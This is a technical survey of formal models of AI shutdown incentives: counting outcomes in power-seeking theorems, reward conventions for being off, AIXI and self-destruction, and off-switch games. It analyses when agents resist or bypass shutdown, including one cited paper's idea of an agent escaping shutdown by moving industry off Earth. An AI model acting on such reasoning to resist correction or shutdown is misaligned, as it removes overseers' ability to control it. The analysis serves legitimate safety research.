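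The parallel is not exact, because Keynes's principle assigns probabilities to what is true, whereas the count at the fork concerns what an agent wants. The assumption is that each ending, such as being off or playing chess, is equally likely to be the robot's favorite, not that each is equally likely to happen. The robot then goes to whichever ending it prefers, so it matters who picks the bay, which has no counterpart in Keynes's example.

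The theorems also don't rely on the principle of indifference. It is a mathematical fact that 18 of the 24 rankings of four endings favor the open door. The principle is needed only to conclude that an unknown agent probably favors it too. Tarsney's results on inclusion and interiority don't involve counting.

Changing from volume to density rescales a quantity. The closest equivalent at the fork is to rescale the rewards, for example by squaring them, which doesn't affect the count. The count can change only if the list of endings changes.

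Such changes also differ from Keynes's because they add or remove information. Anyone who knows a substance's density can work out its specific volume, so neither description contains more information, and nothing about the substance makes one of them the right basis for equal probabilities. The list with five bays, by contrast, contains more information than the list with a single "off". Whether to count the extra detail may have a definite answer, since a given agent either cares which bay it ends up in or doesn't. But the answer depends on the agent's goals, so we can't tell from the layout of the doors alone how many outcomes lie behind each one.

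## Attempts to fix how outcomes are divided

Three quarters of goals favor the open door if "off" counts as one outcome, but only three eighths do if the robot can choose among five storage bays. To decide which figure to use, we would need a rule for dividing outcomes that didn't depend on the modeler's taste. People have looked for such a rule in the agent's design, the content of its goals, the behavior of the environment and how much outcomes differ. We can test each proposal on the five bays and on Dreamland, the network of sheep-counting states.

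### The agent's interface

Turner answers that the people who build an agent, not the people who model it, decide how its states are divided. The builders have to choose what the agent receives as an observation, such as a camera image or a game screen, and what it outputs as an action, such as a number that drives a motor. These encodings form an interface between the agent and the world. If the agent's next observation depends only on its current observation and latest action, the interface and the task's dynamics together determine the MDP.

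On this view, "the nearest 'game over' screen in Pac-Man is really five googolplex states" is a factual claim about the encoding, and it is false. (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) The encodings and the rules of the game are enough to show this, without running the agent.

For the five bays, the answer depends on the robot's sensors. If the robot receives the same blank signal in every bay, "off" counts as one ending and the open door's share is 3/4. If the signal includes the bay's number, there are five "off" endings and the share is 3/8. Similarly, an agent that observes how many sheep it has counted has many states in Dreamland, and most of its possible goals favor going there. If it doesn't observe the sheep, Dreamland is equivalent to the original shutdown state, which was the best choice for at most a quarter of goals.

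Shimi accepted that the interface constrains the MDP, but replied that this only moves the subjective choice to the interface. One could describe Pac-Man with just three states: the start, being caught by the ghost, and surviving. Each direction would then lead to one ending, so avoiding the ghost would no longer keep more options open. Shimi expected practical needs to limit this freedom. Good performance requires enough states to capture what matters in the maze, while simplicity counts against adding a million copies of one screen. Shimi doubted that there is one true encoding, but thought reasonable encodings would mostly lead to the same conclusions about power-seeking.

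Turner answered that the theory doesn't need one true encoding. To make a forecast, one considers how engineers might encode the environment and estimates which rewards they would choose with each encoding. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the robot can't register its bay and a 20 percent chance that it can, with all rankings of the endings it can distinguish equally likely. The open door is then better with probability 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 3/8, or 67.5 percent. Turner thought it plausible, but didn't claim, that the choice of encoding matters little in practice, though in this example it changes the share of rankings for which the open door is better from 3/4 to 3/8.

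Turner is right that the modeler can't divide a finished machine's observations at will. But the interface only limits what the agent can detect, and a robot that can read its bay's number may not care about the number. Turner has since written that the theorems are informative about utility functions that a system holds internally, over the concepts it plans with, and not about optimal policies for a reward function. If so, outcomes shouldn't be counted by listing possible observations, because a system's concepts can ignore details its sensors detect and include things it only infers.

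### What goals can tell apart

Turner later argued that it is practically impossible to specify a goal that assigns an independent reward to each of a trillion states. Real objectives depend on features, such as the dots Pac-Man has eaten or whether a robot hand has solved a Rubik's cube. This suggests counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a feature that goals can depend on.

In Turner's worked example, an agent on a small grid can go left, toward two final states, or right, toward three. If every final state has its own reward, three fifths of the rankings of those states favor going right. If goals instead depend only on the shape drawn where the agent stands, a goal assigns a number to each shape. With a triangle on the left and a circle and a star on the right, at least two thirds of the ways to arrange the three numbers among the shapes favor going right.

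Turner also gives a condition under which a symmetry between states carries over to features. Swapping the states and then reading off their features must give the same result as reading off the features and then swapping the features. For example, swapping the triangle's state for the star's and then reading the feature gives "star". Reading the triangle's state first gives "triangle", which becomes "star" when the two labels are swapped. If the two orders agree for every state, the theorems apply to goals over features.

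The five bays fail this condition if goals depend only on whether the agent is off, playing chess, painting or proving theorems. The "off" door's majority came from swapping three bays with the three pastimes. All the bays now have the same feature, and no relabeling can turn "off" into three different pastimes at once, so the theorems no longer give the "off" door a majority. Counting features directly gives one behind the "off" door and three behind the open door, so the open door's share is 3/4 again. Dreamland likewise becomes a single outcome if goals depend on whether the agent is counting sheep but not on how many.

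But features can also weaken the incentive. If goals depend only on whether the agent is alive, half of them favor dying, even if the states where it is alive outnumber the states where it is dead by a thousand to one.

In another of Turner's grids, the feature is the agent's position. Going left ends at (−1, −1), going right ends at (1, 1), and each goal's reward is a weighted sum of the two coordinates. With weights of 2 and 5, the right side is worth 7 per step and the left side −7, and swapping the weights doesn't change this. With weights of −2 and −5, the left side is better in either order. All goals in the same orbit favor the same side, but different orbits favor different sides, so the environment alone doesn't make most goals favor one side.

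Turner applies the same reasoning to the strategy game StarCraft II, where the reward is a weighted sum of the resources an agent holds at the end. If every weight is negative, Turner expects training to produce an agent that throws its resources away and is then indifferent to losing. If any weight is positive, the agent should learn to gather that resource. Designers would rarely make every weight negative, but that reflects how they choose rewards.

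Even letting goals depend on the agent's own actions can make the incentive to survive disappear. Suppose an agent chooses up or down, then A or B. If it goes up, A and B lead to different observations. If it goes down, it dies, and although the model still has it choose A or B, it observes the same thing either way. When goals depend only on observations, going up offers two outcomes and going down offers one, so two thirds of the rankings favor staying alive. When goals can depend on the complete record of actions and observations, each direction offers two outcomes and the goals split evenly.

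Excluding goals about actions seems reasonable for a machine built to produce results, but less so for a system trained to follow rules about its own conduct, such as never lying. Still, claims about features are easier to check than claims about all possible goals, because researchers can examine the objectives designers write and, to some extent, what trained systems respond to. But the conclusion then applies only to goals about the chosen features, rather than to almost any goal.

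### States that behave alike

Computer scientists often merge the states of a large MDP to make it easier to solve. The standard criterion is bisimulation, which *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) takes from work by Givan, Dean and Greig. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both, and the same probability of moving into each class of bisimilar states. An algorithm can find these classes by starting with all the states in a single class and splitting any class whose members differ in their rewards or in their chances of entering some class, until no more splits are necessary.

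If nobody has specified a goal, the process stops at once with every state in a single class, because there are no rewards to compare and every action leads back into that class with probability 1. "Off", chess and painting therefore merge, and the fork has only one outcome. Ferns and colleagues give a four-state example in which the same thing happens when all rewards are zero.

The modeler can avoid this by supplying an initial division. The algorithm that Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, describe accepts any partition of the states and splits it only as far as the dynamics require. But the result then depends on the partition:

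- If the initial labels are "on" and "off", the five bays merge, but so do the three pastimes. Half the rankings favor the open door.
- If the labels are "off", chess, painting and theorem-proving, only the bays merge, and the share is 3/4.
- If each bay also has its own label, nothing merges and the share is 3/8.

Once the labels are chosen, bisimulation removes some arbitrary distinctions between states. In the example of the student with an unread blog, suppose the labels record only jobs. Two states that differ only in old blog posts then lead to the same jobs after the same actions, so bisimulation merges them, and expulsion again leaves fewer options than enrollment.

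Dreamland's states also merge if they all have the same label, because each leads only to the others. The whole network then becomes one permanent state with the same structure as shutdown. This makes precise Thorstad's suggestion that a sophisticated agent would see through the ruse. But if the labels include a visible count of sheep, states with different counts remain separate.

Castro, Panangaden and Precup, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, compare states by the sequences of rewards and later states that follow each sequence of actions. Under this test, two disconnected regions with identical layouts remain distinct if their states are numbered differently. Castro and colleagues consider such distinctions undesirable, so they replace each state's identity with the group it belongs to, starting with groups of states that have the same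 rewards. Repeatedly refining these groups produces bisimulation. Their method therefore also requires a reward function before it can divide the states.

Ferns and colleagues point out that exact matching is fragile, since a tiny difference in reward or probability separates two states. They propose measuring the distance between states instead. For each action, one version adds 1 − γ times the difference in rewards to γ times the distance between the resulting probabilities of next states. The distance between the states is the largest of these sums. For two permanent endings whose rewards differ by Δ, the next states are the same two endings, so the distance d satisfies

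d = (1 − γ)Δ + γd,

which gives d = Δ. If two bays have rewards of 0.50 and 0.52, they are 0.02 apart, and a modeler who merges everything within 0.05 would treat them as one. But under a goal that gives them rewards of 0.1 and 0.9, they are 0.8 apart. This works well for simplifying a problem with a known goal, but it can't tell us in advance how many outcomes an agent with an unknown goal has.

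### Weighing outcomes by how different they are

Economists who study freedom of choice faced a similar problem. In 1990, Pattanaik and Xu showed in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* that counting options is the only way to measure freedom that meets three plausible conditions. The conditions are that any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, that two options offer more freedom than either one alone, and that adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which offers more. Pattanaik and Xu called the resulting principle "naive".

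Van Hees (2004) recounts their reason in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*. Someone who can travel only by train has as much freedom as someone who can travel only by blue car. By the third condition, the two must still have equal freedom when each also gets the option of a red car. But a train and a red car clearly offer more choice than a blue car and a red car. Counting the endings at the fork has the same defect, because a second storage bay adds as much to the count as chess does.

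Pattanaik and Xu later proposed sorting options into as few groups of similar ones as possible and counting the groups. If all the bays are similar, they form one group. But if the bays stand in a row and each is similar only to its neighbors, they need three groups. If goals ranked groups instead of endings, the open door's share would then be one half against three dissimilar pastimes. Van Hees also objects that the method ignores degrees of difference, so that a blue train and a red bus count as much as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

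*Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* (Bervoets and Gravel, 2006) analyzes a rule that judges a set by its two most dissimilar members. The rule ranks the pastimes above the bays if two of the pastimes differ more than any two bays do. But it ignores everything else in the set, so in the paper's example, walking and taking the train offer as much diversity as those two options plus a car and a bike. A measure by Nehring and Puppe avoids this by adding up the values of all the attributes in a set, but someone has to assign those values. Bervoets and Gravel doubt that biologists could agree on such precise numbers even for animals.

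Agreement on the distances between options would not be enough either. Van Hees revises Pattanaik and Xu's third condition so that a new option adds more to a set it is far from. When the same option is added to two equally ranked sets, the set farther from it then ranks higher. A set that already ranked higher stays higher if it is at least as far from the new option as the other set is. Van Hees first measures the distance from an option to a set as the distance to the set's nearest member.

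Suppose the possible options are vacations of one, two, three and four weeks. A set with only the one-week option and a set with only the four-week option offer equal freedom. If a three-week option is added to both, the first set offers more freedom, because three is farther from one than from four. Adding a two-week option to both doesn't change this, since two is one week from the nearest member of each set. So {1, 2, 3} offers more freedom than {2, 3, 4}. But if the two-week option is added before the three-week option, the same reasoning implies that {2, 3, 4} offers more freedom. Van Hees finds similar contradictions for other ways of measuring the distance to a set.

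These measures concern freedom, so they don't directly measure how many goals favor a door. Similarity affects the count of goals if we assume that agents usually value similar outcomes similarly. Suppose the values of all endings follow the same normal distribution. The values of the three pastimes are independent, while the values of the endings behind the "off" door are correlated to some degree. The table shows the approximate share of goals that favor the open door.

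| Correlation between endings behind the "off" door | Five bays | 96 sheep-counting states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 52% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |

Near-duplicates now matter less than real alternatives, but at any correlation below 1, enough of them will still give the "off" door a majority. A defender of the open door therefore has to claim that agents care very little about the differences between these states, and even less as the number of states grows. The correlation is also an assumption about how goals vary, since the layout of the doors doesn't determine it.

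### Differences that are rational to care about

Another proposal ties the value of a choice to what people could reasonably want. In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson argues that if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, a set of options offers some of that value when rational people may differ about which option is best. The philosopher John Broome applied a similar idea to the division of outcomes in *Weighing Goods* (1991). *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) reconstructs Broome's argument.

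Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences go in a circle, which seems irrational. Maurice can reply that staying home when he could have gone mountaineering is a different outcome from staying home when he could have visited Rome, because turning down mountaineering makes him look like a coward. If these count as two outcomes, the circle disappears. But if people may always divide outcomes this way, they can explain away any circle, and the requirement that preferences not be circular rules nothing out.

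Broome considers two remedies. The first treats outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second allows any division but requires agents to be indifferent between outcomes when there is no rational basis for preferring one. If there is no rational basis for preferring one storage bay to another, the first remedy merges the robot's five bays into one outcome, and the second gives them equal value under every permitted goal. Either way, the open door's share returns to 3/4. Dreamland likewise counts as one outcome if there is no rational basis for preferring one number of sheep to another.

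Broome argues that anyone who accepts either remedy has to hold that some consistent sets of preferences are irrational. Arguments for convergent incentives usually allow for machines with very strange final goals, such as making paperclips. Someone who excludes a preference for bay 3 as irrational has to explain why a preference for paperclips should still be counted. Even a good explanation might not help with prediction, since a capable machine could have the irrational preference anyway.

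A weaker rule would divide outcomes according to what the agent cares about. The philosopher James Dreier defends Maurice in this way, arguing that Maurice's preferences can be rational if he really cares which alternative he turned down. Mamou disputes Dreier's test for this, but agrees that standard decision theory assumes a description that covers everything relevant to the agent. The rule can settle the division when the agent's goals are known. If the robot would give up nothing to be in one bay instead of another, the bays are one outcome for that robot. When the goals are unknown, one has to estimate how many of the possible goals distinguish between the bays.

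Agents that divide outcomes in the same way can still choose differently if some agents are, in Tarsney's terms, easy to please and others hard to please. In his example, applied here to four outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A second position lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is satisfied with every outcome except one prefers the first position, where its chance of satisfaction is 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that is satisfied with only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

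## How shutdown is modeled

In the fork, "off" is an ending like chess or painting, with a reward that depends on the goal. Other models give "off" a reward of zero whatever the agent's goal, let the world continue after the agent is shut down, or give the switch to a person who has reasons for using it. These choices can matter as much as the number of endings, because some of them make an agent seek shutdown when it would otherwise avoid it.

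### Shutdown as an absorbing state

Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a terminal state. Starting from that state, every policy has the same visit distribution, 1/(1 − γ) for that state and 0 for all others, so shutdown counts as a single option.

The agent also keeps collecting one fixed reward after shutdown, because a goal can favor a world in which the machine is off. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* gives an example in the small environment with L1 and L2 on the left and R1 and R2 on the right. If the reward is 3 for shutdown, 2 for L1 and L2, 1 for R1 and R2, and 0 for everything else, the agent shuts itself down, because no other course of events gives it 3 at every later step.

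A less obvious assumption is that once the agent shuts down and stays in one state forever, everything else the model describes stops changing too. If a gardening robot shuts down while the flower beds are dry, they stay dry forever in the model, although in reality it may rain.

The modeler can represent what happens after shutdown by adding states such as "off, beds dry" and "off, beds wet", with probabilities of moving between them. The agent makes no choices in these states, so it still has only one visit distribution and one option. Shutdown is therefore a single option as long as the agent has no influence afterward. But the value of that option becomes an average over what may happen after shutdown, and this can change which goals favor it.

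Suppose the robot can keep the beds wet forever or dry forever if it stays on, while after shutdown the weather makes them permanently wet or permanently dry with equal probability. If "off" is a separate final outcome, this is the fork with k = 2, and "off" comes first in a third of the rankings. If goals concern only the beds, every goal that isn't indifferent between wet and dry favors staying on, compared with two thirds of goals when "off" is a separate outcome.

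### The reward for being off

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal, many tasks end. A common convention represents the end as an absorbing state with a reward of 0. This simplifies the calculations, but it also fixes the value of being shut down relative to every other outcome.

Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.99 earns 0.5 at every step while it is on. Staying on is worth 50 and shutting down is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from the reward for each step the agent is on, staying on is worth −50 and the agent should shut down at once. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally changes no decision, because every course of events loses the same amount, but here the reward for "off" stays at 0.

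The number of options matters only when some endings have positive rewards and others negative ones. Suppose each ending beyond the open door has an independent chance p of a positive reward and otherwise has a negative one. A patient agent then favors the open door unless all k endings are negative, so the share of goals that favor it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance that an ending has a positive reward | One ending | Three endings | Ten endings |
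|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The orbit results don't apply to these goals as a group, because those results rely on comparing each goal with others in which "off" has the reward of chess or painting. The convention rules out those other goals.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) found the same dependence in AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any computable environment. AIXI predicts its next observation by combining predictions from a vast class of possible environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Some of these environments may stop producing observations, so the predicted probabilities can add to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which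 it receives no observations and takes no actions. They prove that a reward-maximizing agent then behaves exactly as if death were an absorbing state with a reward of 0, even though nobody specified a reward for death.

An agent that knows its environment never takes an action that leads to certain death if rewards can't be negative and some available action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore changes death from the worst possible result to the best.

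Martin and colleagues suggest giving an agent negative rewards as a safeguard, so that it would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself toward superintelligence. They acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous in its own way and would need a safe means of self-destruction.

A further problem for an agent that has to learn about its environment is that it can never observe its own death. Suppose it starts out believing that its environment is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10 percent risk of death at every step. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the risky environment a probability of only about 11 percent, even if that is the environment it is in. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk from the actions it takes approaches zero in the long run. It would have less and less reason to spend resources on protecting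 itself. But it can go on believing that an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the missing probability can represent total ignorance about what comes next just as naturally as it represents death. A cautious agent can handle this ignorance by assuming the worst possible continuation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst continuation is 0 forever, which has the same value as death. If they lie between −1 and 0, it is −1 forever, so the agent has a reason to avoid the missing probability instead of seeking it, and shifting the rewards no longer makes the agent suicidal.

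The effect also appeared in trained systems. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied programs that learn by imitating an expert. One network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert rather than the learner, and the learner gets more reward when D is higher. Two common formulas for the reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Under both, the learner implicitly gets a reward of 0 after the task ends.

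In a small example, the positive formula gives the learner a reason to delay the end of the task, even though the expert went straight to it. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the task ends. The learner can go back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. Kostrikov and colleagues calculate rewards of about 0.30 for moving from state 1 to state 2, 0.48 for reaching the goal and close to 0 for going back. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route is worth about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06.

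"Discriminator-Actor-Critic" reports an experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose task ends if it falls. The robot's reward came from a discriminator, a network normally trained to tell an expert's moves from the robot's. In this experiment the discriminator was untrained and gave D = 0.5 for every move, so the robot received the same positive reward at each step and zero after a fall. It still reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations. The rewards gave the robot a reason to stay up even without a choice among futures, since no way of staying up was better than any other.

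Negative rewards had the opposite effect. One related method gives mostly negative rewards early in training, when the discriminator can easily distinguish a beginner from an expert, and learners commonly end the task early to avoid more of them. Kostrikov and colleagues corrected both biases by having the program learn the absorbing state's reward from the demonstrations. On robot-arm tasks that reward speed, a learner that used the positive formula without this correction failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. The corrected program quickly learned to imitate the expert.

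So if a system avoids the end of its task, we have to check what reward it gets after the end before counting that avoidance as evidence for the argument from unequal options.

### A world that goes on without the agent

Tarsney defines outcomes as the final results of everything that happens, whether or not the agent is there to influence it, so he doesn't need to assign a reward to being "off". His case for survival assumes, with what he calls "a modicum of idealization", that a surviving agent can, by doing nothing, get the only lottery available to a destroyed agent. Survival then includes every option that destruction offers, so it is at least as good as destruction for every goal.

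He expects survival usually to satisfy interiority as well, in which case every agent with preferences strictly favors survival. For example, if the gardening robot shuts down, the beds have a 50 percent chance of being wet, and if it stays on, it can raise or lower that chance. Interiority fails when the lottery after shutdown lies on the boundary of what a survivor can get. If rain is certain, a robot that wants wet beds gains nothing by staying on, but one that wants dry beds still benefits. If both goals are equally likely and robots break ties at random, 3/4 of them stay on.

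The idealization is that an idle machine has the same effect on the world as an absent one. In practice, an idle machine still uses electricity and takes up space, and people react to its presence.

Suppose a town's engineers are building a clinic. If a machine is off, they all work on the clinic, which then has a 90 percent chance of opening on time. If the machine is on, half of them stay behind to watch it, and the chance is 60 percent if the machine is idle, 80 percent if it helps as much as it can, and zero if it sabotages the work. A machine whose goal is for the clinic to open on time should be off, and one whose goal is for it to open late should be on. If the two goals are equally likely, the probability that the machine's goal favors staying on is only one half, even though the machine can choose from a range of lotteries when it is on and has only one when it is off.

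If the machine's help could raise the chance to 95 percent, it could also match the 90 percent by helping a little less, and survival would again include everything that shutdown offers. Tarsney's argument therefore depends on the machine having some way of staying on that has the same result as being off. Idleness is the simplest candidate, but not necessarily the only one. This assumption is more likely to hold for a very capable agent, which can make up for the effects of its presence, than for a weak one.

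A machine that can switch itself off can avoid being switched off now and do it itself a minute later. Its options if it survives therefore include nearly everything that shutdown offers, but this supports only an incentive to keep the choice. In the first version of the clinic example, half the machines would use that choice to switch themselves off.

People's reactions can also change whether resisting shutdown is worthwhile. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which people who suspect that an agent has reasons to seize control may shut it down first, and an agent that expects this has more reason to avoid shutdown. The paper criticizes the common practice of modeling the chance of shutdown as fixed from outside or as the result of a short-term interaction on Earth. It suggests that an agent might gradually reduce its exposure to shutdown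 by moving industry off Earth, which would change how confrontation compares with cooperation in the meantime.

The operators' reaction can also make resistance backfire. Suppose a coffee robot faces a 10 percent chance of shutdown if it leaves its switch alone, and a 20 percent chance that its operators notice and turn it off if it tries to disable the switch. It then has a 90 percent chance of delivering the coffee if it leaves the switch alone and an 80 percent chance if it interferes, so it should not resist, even though it gains nothing from being off. In Russell's toy example, pressing the button carried no such risk. Tarsney similarly argues that pursuing power in a world with many powerful actors is risky and closes off some attractive options, so the convergence results may predict little about what agents do there.

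### The off-switch game

In the models so far, the agent's goal has nothing to do with why someone might press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot whose only goal is to do what is best for a particular person, but which isn't sure what that is. It has an action in mind. Let U be the value of that action to the person, with being off counted as 0. The robot has three choices:

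- It can act at once and bypass the switch, which is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, so that the person either allows it or presses the switch.

A rational person who knows U allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. The result is therefore worth max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least U and at least 0, and the same must hold on average:

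E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off. Suppose the robot thinks the action has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4. If the robot waits, the person prevents the bad case, so waiting is worth 8. Waiting is better than acting by the average harm the person prevents, here 4, and better than switching off by the average benefit she allows, here 8. Both advantages are positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

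The inequality also shows that the robot has no reason to switch itself off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes among the aims of work on shutdown that an agent should neither block the shutdown mechanism nor force its use. "Off" can be counted as 0 in this game because U is the difference in value between acting and being off, so making both better by the same amount would not change the robot's choice.

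The result depends on the link between the person's decision and the robot's goal. Suppose lightning, instead of a person, switches the robot off 20 percent of the time, whatever the action is worth. Waiting is then worth only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so the robot should act at once. A robot with a goal unrelated to the person's interests is in much the same position, since it can't learn from her decision how well the action serves its own goal. The off-switch game therefore describes one kind of goal that favors leaving the switch alone, but doesn't show that most goals do.

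Even a robot with that goal has no reason to wait unless it is uncertain. If it is sure that the action is worth 4 and the person mistakenly presses the switch with probability e, waiting is worth 4(1 − e), which is less than 4 for any e above zero. The uncertain robot can tolerate some mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which is more than 4 when e is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of when to stop it, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

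They also derive a formula for this balance. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

σ²s − |μ|c.

Here s is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, and c is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term measures the benefit of her judgment, and the second is what the robot would lose if her overrides were random.

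*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that making a robot too uncertain gives it a strong incentive to ask but leaves it too inefficient to be useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making a robot defer reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

Asking also takes up people's time. If each request in the example reduced the payoff by 5, waiting would be worth 3 and the robot should act at once. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) subtracts separate penalties for asking and for overseeing, so a correction is worthwhile only if it prevents a loss greater than the two penalties combined.

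The original game has a single round, and the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might have a reason to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide whether to act. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many states, in which an AI system either acts or asks and a person either trusts or oversees it. In this version, the system's reason to permit oversight comes from the rewards it has learned to expect rather than from built-in doubt about what the person wants.

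### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The person is still rational and still wants the same result as the AI system, but each may have information the other lacks.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files, and her AI assistant has obtained code to do it. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. Only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

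| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, she learns nothing about the code from its request. On version 1.0, the code is worth an average of −1 to her, so she stops it. On version 2.0, it is worth an average of 2, so she allows it. Across both versions, the result is worth an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

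They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She then knows that any request means the code is modern, so she stops it on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. The average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The improvement comes entirely from running legacy code on version 1.0. She would otherwise have stopped that useful code because it might have been modern code, which would have crashed her computer.

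In this example, the assistant bypasses the switch to benefit her, not to survive or keep its options open. Someone who saw only that it sometimes acted without permission couldn't tell this motive from the one in the coffee example.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the person's information makes the assistant's redundant, there is an optimal arrangement in which the assistant always waits. If the assistant's information makes the person's redundant, there is an optimal arrangement in which it never waits. However, giving the person more information does not always make the assistant wait more often.

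The counterexample adds a version 1.1. Type A code is worth 1 on version 1.0, −2 on version 1.1 and 3 on version 2.0, while type B code is worth −5, 3 and 3 on the same versions. If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by waiting with both types, which is worth 1 on average. If she sees the full number, it does best by running type A at once and waiting only with type B, which is worth 4/3 on average. Once she can tell version 1.0 from version 1.1, it helps her to know that the code is type B, and the assistant can signal this only by not waiting with type A. Giving the person more information can therefore make the assistant wait less often, and so can giving the assistant less.

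Communication helps if there is enough of it. In the original example, if the assistant could tell her the type of code, she could make the right decision in all four cases, the average would rise to 2, and the assistant could always wait. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that in a version where the person sends the robot a message, she has no incentive to lie. But even honest messages can be too limited. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the assistant one more possible message changes its best behavior from always waiting to almost never waiting.

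A model can also let the value of being off depend on the situation. Switching off a robot may be harmless while it is sweeping the floor but not while it is holding up a beam. The person then has to compare letting the robot act with switching it off in each situation, and either of them may know something the other doesn't about what would happen after shutdown.

### What the models predict

The models give different predictions even for one simple robot. Suppose the gardening robot wants the beds to be wet, the beds are dry, and rain is certain to soak them for good soon after the robot is due to be switched off. If the model freezes the world at shutdown, the beds stay dry, so the robot should resist shutdown. It should also resist if every wet step is worth 1 and every step after shutdown is worth 0, because the rain then adds no value. In Tarsney's model the rain counts, so the robot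 has no reason to prefer staying on if the brief dry spell makes no difference to the final outcome. If the gardener also keeps the beds covered while the robot is running, to protect its electronics, the robot should prefer to be off.

| Model | When the agent avoids shutdown | What the model leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbing state whose reward depends on the goal | For most goals, if the agent can reach several other permanent endings | Changes in the world after shutdown, and people's reasons for using the switch |
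| Absorbing state with a reward of 0 | If it can expect positive rewards while it is on | Goals that "off" could serve well or badly |
| One lottery after destruction | For all or most goals, if staying on can reproduce that lottery | The costs of running, and people's reactions to a running machine |
| Off-switch game | If the person makes too many mistakes for the robot's level of uncertainty | Robots with unrelated goals, private information, the cost of asking and later rounds |
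| Partially observable off-switch game | Sometimes, even with a rational person, if each side has private information | Robots with unrelated goals, the cost of asking and later rounds |

Tarsney's model is the best starting point for asking what most goals favor, because it lets goals depend on what happens after shutdown and shows what an agent that stays on must be able to reproduce. The two off-switch games show how a particular goal can remove the incentive to stay on or create a different one. All five models treat "off" as final, so none covers a machine that someone can switch on again.

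## Whether switching off or retraining an AI system is a permanent loss of options

An absorbing state is a good model of a robot melted down for scrap. But most AI systems are software, and people who shut down software usually keep what they need to restart it. The behavior of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Many computers can run the same weights at once, and a disk can store them when none are running. "Shutdown" can therefore mean several different events, and the futures that remain possible vary greatly between them.

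### What people mean by shutdown

| Event | What stays reachable | Who controls it | Which goal it then serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending one run, such as a conversation | Whatever other runs of the same weights can do | Users and operators | The same goal, if it comes from the weights |
| Pausing a run | What the run could do before, except where a chance has expired | Whoever can resume the run | The same goal |
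| Withdrawing a model and storing its weights | What the model could do, if someone runs it again | The developer | The same goal, once the model runs again |
| Deleting every copy of the weights | Nothing, unless someone trains a similar model | Nobody | None |
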